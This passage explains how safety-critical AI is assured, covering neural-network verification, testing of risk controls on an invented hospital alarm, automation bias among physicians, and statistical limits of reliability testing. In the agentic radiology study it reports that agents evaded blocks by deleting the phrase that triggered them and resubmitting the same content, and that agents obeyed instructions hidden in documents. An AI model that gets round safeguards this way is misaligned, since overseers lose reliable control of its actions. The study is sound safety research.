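- If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, the first term is 0, so *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is at most 1.

Every possible input belongs to at least one case, so *y* never exceeds 1. It reaches 1 when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, so no tighter upper bound exists. A million random tests would also have produced no value above 1, but they would not have ruled out a higher value at an untested input.

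Splitting can double the number of cases at each ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Verification tools therefore split only when necessary. A ReLU needs no split if the bounds show that its input is always positive or always negative over the whole set. The tools also use bounds that vary with the inputs, which preserve some of the relationships between values that plain intervals lose. Combining bounds with selective splitting is called *branch and bound*.

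### How far verification has come

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools on 553 networks and 3,618 problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solved it by proving the property or finding an input that violated it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six sets of problems.

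| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to prevent aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Ten requirements on the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Stable estimates, changes in the expected direction, outputs within set ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after a tiny change to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
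| Power grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | Physical limits exceeded by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | Same sign after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification with VGG16 | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG16, the largest network, but left 77 problems unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain more complicated operations, and the designers of the transformer problem set had removed the problems that a simpler method could prove.

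Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this may reduce its accuracy. One network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value classified 83.5 per cent of test images from the CIFAR-10 collection correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, a tool could also prove that no such change would cause an error. When the developers trained the same type of network to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the two figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

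Today's large language models have billions of parameters and accept almost any text. Zheng and colleagues say it is very difficult to scale formal verification to such models and to specify what to prove about them. They recommend concentrating proofs on smaller components whose correct behaviour people can define. Similarly, in the competition's sentence problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only a small classifier of about 4,000 parameters that receives this list.

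Verification tools are software and can contain errors. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, did so 94 times. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no equally simple check for a claimed proof. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample in that set, so the competition could not show whether ACT was right. Ladner and colleagues list independently checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

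Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers. If an output lies extremely close to a limit, rounding can push it across that limit.

### What a proof leaves open

Even a correct proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down. The maker of the hospital alarm might prove that a lower pulse never raises the score, because a racing heart is a warning sign. But a pulse that drops from 70 to 30 is an emergency, so the proved property would be a dangerous fault. A doctor could spot this mistake, but the verification tool could not detect it because the model satisfies the property.

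The proof also applies only to the inputs that the property describes. One group of problems in the competition concerns a robot's camera that moves slightly while the network identifies an object. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than the camera moves when a robot drives over a door sill. In another group, a second neural network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proofs cover every image that this network can generate within the chosen range, but those images may not include every way people slant their handwriting.

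The set can also be too broad. In the sentence problems, the set is a box drawn around the numerical versions of one sentence and its paraphrases. The box contains other points that may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample there may never occur in use. A paraphrase that nobody thought of can also lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

The alarm's maker might prove a property for every pulse between 30 and 220. If the sensor slips off a patient's finger and the monitor records a pulse of zero, the proof does not cover that reading.

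## Testing whether a risk control works

Suppose the maker tests two copies of the hospital alarm on the same 500 old records. The fixed threshold works in one copy, but a programmer has left it switched off in the other. Both copies score 92 per cent, because the test runs only the model. The 40 patients whom the model misses depend on the threshold and the nurse's review, and the score does not measure whether either would catch them.

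Risk can even rise when the model's score improves. Suppose the threshold and the nurses together overlook 8 of those 40 patients. A new version of the model misses only 25, but the nurses trust it more and review patients less carefully, so 10 now go unnoticed. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI systems, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors without noticing them.

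### Whether the control is in place and whether it works

ISO 14971 requires separate checks that a control is in place and that it is effective. According to van Vroonhoven, the maker can do the first check during design verification and the second during design validation.

A risk control that works at the factory can fail at the hospital. Ward staff may have muted the alarm or raised its threshold. The threshold check may also run on the same server as the model, so that one crash stops both. Testers therefore have to check the installed system with the ward's own settings and deliberately cause the faults that the control should survive.

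To measure effectiveness, testers have to track what happens to the patient. If the threshold alarm sounds for 80 per cent of the patients the model misses, and a nurse responds in time to three quarters of these alarms, the alarm helps 60 per cent of the missed patients, so a tester who counted only alarms would overestimate the protection.

### Misses, false alarms and new hazards

A control's *miss rate* is the share of the system's dangerous failures that the control does not stop. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases in which it intervenes. Testers need both, because an alarm that sounded for every patient would have a miss rate of zero but be useless.

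In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the threshold catches 3 of the 5 patients whom the model misses, so its miss rate is 40 per cent. If it also triggers an alarm for 95 of the 950 patients who never deteriorate, its false alarm rate is 10 per cent. At that rate, the nurses answer about 32 false alarms for every missed patient they help, because patients who never deteriorate far outnumber those the model misses.

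ISO 14971 has a separate clause on risks that arise from the controls. One such risk is alarm fatigue, in which nurses who hear too many false alarms respond slowly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid. If the threshold's false alarms made nurses respond too late to even one in ten of the model's 45 correct messages, four or five patients would lose timely help, more than the three whom the threshold saves.

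The maker could raise the limit to 35 breaths a minute. Suppose this cuts false alarms from 95 to 19, but the threshold now helps only two of the five missed patients, so its miss rate rises to 60 per cent. The ward may still be safer. The maker can find out only by testing the whole alarm with the control attached and counting all the patients who get help in time.

A control can also be overloaded. Van Vroonhoven gives the example of one that has to handle two independent risks at once. The nurse's review might be the backup both for patients the model misses and for laboratory results that arrive late. If the network fails one night, the nurse may not have time for both.

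### From hazard to residual risk

In the earlier risk estimate, the model missed 5 patients in 1,000, 40 per cent of them came to serious harm without help, and the maker's plan allowed such harm to 5 patients in 10,000. If *m* is the combined miss rate of the threshold and the nurse's review, the plan requires

0.005 × *m* × 0.4 ≤ 0.0005

so *m* can be at most 0.25. The maker now has a limit for the controls and can write it into the plan before testing them.

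| Step | Hospital alarm (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The score stays low while a patient gets worse |
| Controls | The fixed threshold and the nurse's review |
| Test that they are in place | Disconnect the model, enter a breathing rate of 31 and listen for the alarm; check that a review takes place on every shift |
| Test of effectiveness | Follow 200 patients whom the model missed and count how many get help in time |
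| Acceptance limit | The controls together miss at most 25 per cent of these patients |
| Result | They miss 40 of the 200, or 20 per cent |
| Residual risk | 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 4 patients in 10,000 |

The alarm can fail even if its controls pass. If 60 per cent of the patients whom both controls miss are seriously harmed, instead of 40 per cent, the residual risk is 6 in 10,000.

Finding 200 patients whom the model has missed takes about 40,000 patients. Makers therefore have a strong incentive to stage failures instead.

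### When the system and its control fail together

Suppose a later version of the model fails dangerously in only 1 in 1,000 cases. To test the controls, the maker takes the records of seriously ill patients, sets the model's score to zero and checks whether the threshold is triggered or a nurse responds. The controls miss 1 per cent of these staged failures. The maker multiplies 1/1,000 by 1/100 and reports a residual failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

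The maker then collects patients whom the model really missed, and finds that the controls miss 20 per cent of them. The residual rate is 1/1,000 × 1/5, or 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the reported figure. Neither the model nor the controls have changed. The maker had used the wrong probability in the calculation, which should be:

*P*(both fail) = *P*(model fails) × *P*(control fails | model fails)

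The vertical bar means "given that". The maker may replace the last term with the control's miss rate on other cases only if the control is no more likely to fail when the model fails.

A risk control may miss the same patients the model misses, for several reasons. The model and the threshold may read the same faulty sensor. Some patients are hard for everyone to catch because they look well until shortly before they collapse. A nurse who sees a low score may also look less closely. Staged failures tend to leave out all three situations, since testers usually pick patients who are obviously ill.

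Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 that this is to be expected because some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs tend to fail on the same ones.

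Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a language model. Clinicians first judge each case without help, the model judges the same case from the same information, and evaluators compare both answers with an agreed correct one. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

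The clinicians are wrong in 95 cases, or 9.5 per cent, and the model in 75, or 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, but both are wrong in 15. As a control on the model, the clinicians therefore miss 15 of its 75 errors, or 20 per cent, which is about twice their overall error rate.

Measuring the overlap in errors takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence. A tool passes only if the audit is precise enough to rule out a higher figure. At the error rates in the example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent with 20,000.

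Staged failures are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and a control that misses an obvious emergency needs no further testing. But testers cannot use them to measure the miss rate needed to estimate the residual risk. To measure it, they have to run the model on realistic cases, keep those it gets wrong and present them to the control. A new version of the model may fail on different patients, so the old miss rate may not apply to it.

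### Human review as a control

Makers often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. As with any other risk control, they need to measure how often that person misses one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers did not insert any errors, so all the wrong advice came from the system's own mistakes.

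The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report also make it possible to work out what happened when the AI was wrong:

| AI's answer | Decisions | Physician wrong before seeing it | Physician wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 171 (27%) | 67 (10%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 44 (48%) | 61 (66%) |

Working alone, the physicians were wrong on 29 per cent of all questions, but on 48 per cent of those that the AI got wrong. After seeing the AI's wrong advice, they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that conflicted with it. As a risk control, they therefore missed 66 per cent of the AI's errors, more than twice what their overall unaided error rate would suggest.

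Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one passage seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so some other feature of the questions may explain part of the difference. The physicians were also answering written questions online, with no patient to examine.

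A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that wrong advice causes errors, though the researchers planted the mistakes in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained the planted mistakes. This group scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the mistakes did not affect the other three cases, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the trial measured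 the effect of offering bad advice, which some physicians never read.

Reviewers may also miss errors when their only task is to check the AI's text. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the participants failed to correct the errors adequately, and that they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without any edits.

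*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a better result, from a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Accuracy fell after the AI's advice in only 32 readings (0.6 per cent), and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The 0.6 per cent rate is low partly because the AI was seldom wrong. The 12 harmful adoptions amount to one in ten of the AI's errors, which is still far better than in the dermatology study.

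Changing how people review can lower the miss rate. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it, so nurses on the ward could assess each patient before opening the model's score. The order also affects the AI. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases in which a language model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3 per cent of the time when it answered first.

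Another option is to warn the reviewer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT's advice, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal showing how accurate three other language models had rated the advice. Their scores averaged 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half. But the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and the signal may be green when ChatGPT makes a mistake that the other three models share.

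The hospital alarm is also difficult to test because its most dangerous failure is not going off when it should. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the aid did not flag. A test of the nurses' review therefore has to include patients who are getting worse while the model's score stays low, along with enough healthy patients that the nurses do not expect every patient to have an emergency.

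### An automatic safeguard

Fatigue does not affect automatic checks, but they can also fail on the same cases as the system they guard. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards on six AI agents, which are language models that can take actions in other software. The agents wrote entries in a simulated hospital record, such as whether anyone had informed a doctor of an urgent finding. The researchers wrote 48 cases and made second versions of 43 by adding misleading information, such as a transfer letter naming the wrong side of the body.

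Every agent worked through all 91 versions three times: with ordinary access permissions only, with 11 fixed rules that checked each entry before the system saved it, and with the rules plus a second language model as a checker. This made 1,638 runs in total. The safeguards returned blocked entries to the agent, which could revise them.

| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error | Blocked actions | Share of blocks that were justified |
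|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 0 | – |
| Rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Rules and checker | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together, the rules and the checker removed about a third of the serious errors. The effect of the rules alone was too small to distinguish from chance. About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. The false alarm rate is a different figure, the share of all the harmless actions the agents attempted that were blocked. The unnecessary blocks did little damage in the simulation because the agents tried again, but in a hospital some might take up a person's time.

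Blocking a wrong action did not always prevent the harm. Of the 170 runs in which the safeguards correctly blocked at least one action, 41 still ended with a serious error. Sometimes the agent deleted the phrase that had triggered the block and submitted the misleading content again. A test that counted only correct blocks would have recorded these 41 runs as successes.

Before the main study, the checker stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks in which an agent obeyed instructions hidden in a document. In the main study, it removed only about a fifth of the serious errors that remained with the rules in place. The comparison is not exact, because the misleading documents in the main study contained no instructions, but a hospital that relied on the scripted tests would have expected much more protection. For two of the agents, the researchers tried a more capable model as the checker and found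 no further reduction. They suggest that the remaining errors are hard to catch because the false information looks well supported.

All the cases were invented, and Eminovic and colleagues describe the combined results for the six agents as exploratory. The effects on individual agents were too uncertain to show which benefited.

### What Article 9 of the AI Act requires

Article 9 of the AI Act requires both testing and an acceptable level of residual risk. In the adopted text, as published in the online AI Act Explorer, paragraph 5 requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and paragraphs 6 to 8 set out what testing must do.

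Under Article 9(6), providers must test a system to identify the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Testing only the model's accuracy would not show whether a threshold or a nurse's review is the better control. The requirements include acceptable residual risk and human oversight, so a provider that relies on the nurse's review to make the risk acceptable has good reason to test that review. However, unlike ISO 14971, Article 9 does not expressly require a test of each control's effectiveness.

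Article 9(7) allows tests in real-world conditions under the rules in Article 60. Article 9(8) requires testing during development, as appropriate, and in every case before the provider sells the system or puts it into service. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity that testers measure, such as the share of patients missed by the model whom the controls also miss. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on that quantity, such as 25 per cent. The provider chooses both, and Article 9 does not specify how many cases the provider must test.

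The European Commission's 2021 proposal used "preliminarily defined" instead, which could mean that the metrics were provisional because nobody yet knew which ones would be suitable. The adopted wording more clearly means limits that the provider sets before the test, though the provider may still revise them for later tests. The legislators also dropped a sentence saying that testing did not need to go beyond what was necessary for the system's intended purpose.

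The adopted Article 9 keeps other features of the proposal. It still does not specify who must carry out the tests, so providers can presumably hire a laboratory as long as they remain responsible for the result. Providers must manage risk throughout a system's life, but the explicit duty to test covers only the period before release. The article also does not require a check, such as an internal audit, of whether the provider's risk management as a whole is effective.

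Article 9(3) limits the provider's duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A shortage of nurses that leaves alarms unanswered may therefore fall outside Article 9, even though it can make the control useless. The article also does not expressly require providers to test controls on the system's own failures. A provider could set a limit of 1 per cent missed cases in advance, meet it with staged emergencies and record a pass, while the controls miss 20 per cent of the patients whom the model actually overlooks.

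## What a run of passed tests shows about the failure rate

Suppose the maker of the hospital alarm tests the model on 1,000 patients who deteriorated, and the model flags every one in time. The model could still miss other patients, since a model that misses 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of flagging all 1,000 in such a test. The maker can, however, calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

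### The limit that a clean run supports

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in a single test. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough tests to make such a run unlikely at that rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact minimum is 2,995 tests without a failure.

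"95 per cent confidence" here means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would pass all 2,995 tests at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe about the system before the test.

If one test fails, the testers can still reach the same limit, but they need more tests. They now add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

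(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

If one test fails, it takes about 4,740 tests to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If two fail, it takes about 6,290. The testers should decide beforehand how many failures they will allow. If the maker instead starts a new run of 2,995 tests after every failure, a model that misses 1 patient in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing each run, and is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 runs.

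The same test often rejects good systems. A model that misses 1 in 2,000 patients has half the failure rate that the limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. Even a model that misses 1 in 10,000 is rejected about one time in four.

The calculation also applies to risk controls. In the earlier example, the alarm's controls missed 40 of 200 patients, or 20 per cent, against a limit of 25 per cent. If their true miss rate were 25 per cent, they would still miss 40 or fewer in about 6 per cent of tests. The result therefore falls just short of 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit, though 39 misses would have been few enough.

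### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes *p* is constant, so the system must stay the same throughout the test. If the maker retrains the model after 2,000 tests without a failure, those results apply to the old model, and the maker needs a separate argument for counting any of them towards the new one.

The test cases must also represent real use, because a system's failure rate depends on the environment it is used in. Suppose the alarm misses 1 in 50 dialysis patients and nobody else. If dialysis patients make up 2 per cent of the test cases, the failure rate in the test is 1 in 2,500. On a kidney ward where half the patients are on dialysis, it is 1 in 100. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

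Each test must provide new information. The alarm computes a score every 15 minutes, so one patient who stays for 32 days produces more than 3,000 scores. If the model handles this patient well on the first day, it will probably do so on the second, and the 3,000 scores show little about how it handles anyone else. The maker should count patients instead of scores, though patients from a single hospital may still be too alike for each to provide new information.

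Finally, testers have to notice every failure. If they recognise only half of the missed patients, perhaps because the records do not show when the decline began, a clean run puts a bound only on the rate of failures they would have recognised. They then need about 5,990 clean tests instead of 2,995 to put the same bound on the overall failure rate.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

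Some systems must fail far less often than once in 1,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

To find out how much testing would support such a figure, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which begins with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test. They first consider an observer who knows nothing and regards every rate *λ* as equally plausible. The system then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of this is *e*^(−*λt*₀), which is small when *λ* is high, so the clean run makes high rates less plausible. The observer's belief about *λ*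 now has the density *t*₀*e*^(−*λt*₀). The chance of surviving another *t* hours is the average of *e*^(−*λt*) over this density:

∫ *e*^(−*λt*) · *t*₀*e*^(−*λt*₀) d*λ* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), with the integral running over all rates from zero upwards

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. The median time to the next failure always equals the failure-free time already observed. A median of a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 114 years.

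Littlewood and Strigini accept that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the median time to failure is a million hours. In one example, the observer must already give the system a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this only to 50 per cent, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief.

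Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from testing a command and control system whose programmers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. The table shows the system's total running time under test and the estimated mean time to the next failure, in the same units.

| Failures so far | Total time on test | Estimated mean time to next failure |
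|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and testers can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time.

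Another proposal is to combine several programs written by separate teams. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million uses. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. Confirming the combined rate directly would take about 300 million uses without a joint failure, and combining programs was meant to avoid tests on this scale. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment showed that separately written programs fail together much more often than independence predicts.

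Aviation authorities responded by leaving a required failure rate out of the guidance for certifying aircraft software. The guidance, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, says that the available methods of estimating software errors could not be trusted enough for this purpose, and it describes good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini think this falls far short of the assurance needed, because nobody can work out from a list of good practices how often the software will fail.

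### Road tests of driverless cars

Driverless cars raise the same problem with less extreme numbers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far they would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles.

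The table shows the distances for three aims, all at 95 per cent confidence. The times in brackets are for a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, without a single failure, that the rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
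| Estimate a rate like that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a 20% lower rate are safer than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The top row gives the shortest distances because it assumes no failures. Cars as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so they would almost certainly fail that test. The bottom row is more realistic for cars that are only somewhat safer than human drivers. If the improvement were 5 per cent instead of 20, the required distance would be 215 billion miles.

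The hospital alarm has the same difficulty. Its residual risk, an invented figure, is 4 seriously harmed patients in 10,000, 20 per cent below the maker's limit of 5. By the formula behind the bottom row, the maker would need to follow about 247,000 patients for an 80 per cent chance of confirming directly that the rate is below the limit. Multiplying separately measured factors, as the maker did earlier, requires far fewer patients, but the result depends on whether the maker has included every way the alarm can fail.

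More cars would shorten the tests. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) estimates that a fleet of 10,000 would need six weeks, but a fleet of that size amounts to widespread deployment. Such deployment has since begun. According to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, nearly as many as the imagined fleet of 100 would cover in a year. Those miles can support claims of much lower failure rates than a test before release can, but Waymo was already running a public taxi service while it collected them. Staged deployment, in which a maker puts a few systems into use and adds more as the evidence grows, is meant to limit the harm done while that evidence is collected.

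### What other evidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. An assessor usually has other evidence, such as the maker's record, simulations, proofs and knowledge of the design, and can include it all in a Bayesian prior. If that evidence justifies strong confidence before the test, a much shorter test may be enough.

Littlewood and Strigini examined several such sources and found that most support only modest claims. Suppose a company has built eight systems by the same method and all eight met their reliability requirement. If we know nothing else about the method, the chance that the ninth will also succeed is only (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 per cent. Even this figure assumes that the ninth system resembles the other eight in every way that matters, which may not hold if it is the company's first learned system.

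A mathematical proof, like those in VNN-COMP, can support a strong prior, but only for the property and inputs it covers.

Makers also have reason to measure reliability wherever the evidence allows it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can do this in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He expects standards not to require it because it is not always practical, so a maker that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

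### Conservative Bayesian inference

A prior has to assign a plausibility to every possible failure rate, and no assessor has evidence that detailed. An assessor might be able to defend the statement "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", but many different priors are consistent with it. Choosing one because it makes the mathematics easy may add optimism that nobody has justified, and this choice can determine the result when a test produces few or no failures.

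*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids the need to choose a single prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with that statement, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test. Researchers first developed the method for conventional safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues extended it to systems that sometimes fail and applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem.

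In one example, a company wants to build cars that cause a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Based on the design and earlier checks, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the company has succeeded. The assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident of a weaker claim, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

The least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent on cars that only just meet the company's target. It puts the remaining 10 per cent on cars that are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Much more dangerous cars would probably kill someone during the test, so a clean run would count strongly against them. Slightly dangerous cars are the hardest to rule out. The effect is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary car designs, each driven for 69 million miles:

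| | Designs before the test | Designs without a death after 69 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times safer than human drivers | 900 | 893 |
| Slightly more dangerous than human drivers | 100 | 47 |

Of the 940 designs that have not caused a death, 893 (95 per cent) are safe. The assessor therefore needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. If the assessor had started only 10 per cent confident, the method would require 476 million.

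The reduction in test miles comes from the prior, which the assessor has to defend. To show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, the assessor must already be 90 per cent confident that they are 100 times safer. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on a separate safety system that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They still regard justifying strong enough priors for such cars as an unsolved problem. The assessor also cannot claim a death rate lower than the company's target, however many miles the cars drive without a death, because the prior contains no evidence for a lower rate.

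By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death raises the distance needed for the same claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior also changes to one in which cars that meet the target are almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such cars would hardly ever kill anyone, so under this prior the death is strong evidence that the tested cars miss the target.

The method is practical for less demanding claims. Suppose the hospital alarm's assessor is 90 per cent confident that the model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, and wants 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Under the least favourable prior, the assessor then needs about 830 clean tests instead of 2,995. With a starting confidence of 50 per cent, the assessor needs about 3,270, so a weak prior does not reduce the number of tests.

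### Logs that do not separate types of failure

Even a cautious method can give an overly optimistic result if the data leave out something important. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a driverless car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

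While there are no failures, the type of log makes no difference. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the same number of clean decisions for 95 per cent confidence in both cases. After one failure, the results differ enormously. They also depend on what the assessor can say about the lowest rates that are realistic:

| What the assessor knows | Clean decisions needed to regain 95% confidence |
|---|---|
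| A failure occurred, but not its type | About 10 billion |
| The type of failure, and a lowest realistic rate for each type | About 10 trillion |
| The type of failure, but a lowest realistic rate only for both types together | No number is enough |

The figures in the upper two rows are for a monitor that made about 900 billion failure-free decisions before it failed. The bottom row applies to a failure-free run of any length.

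This happens because the assessor must allow for the least favourable prior. If the log records that the monitor missed a danger, the assessor must consider the possibility that good monitors never miss dangers and fail only by intervening unnecessarily. If so, this monitor cannot be a good one, and no later success can change that. The assessor can exclude this possibility only with evidence that even good monitors sometimes miss dangers. With the less detailed log, the same failure could have been an unnecessary intervention, which a good monitor sometimes makes, so it reduces the assessor's confidence less.

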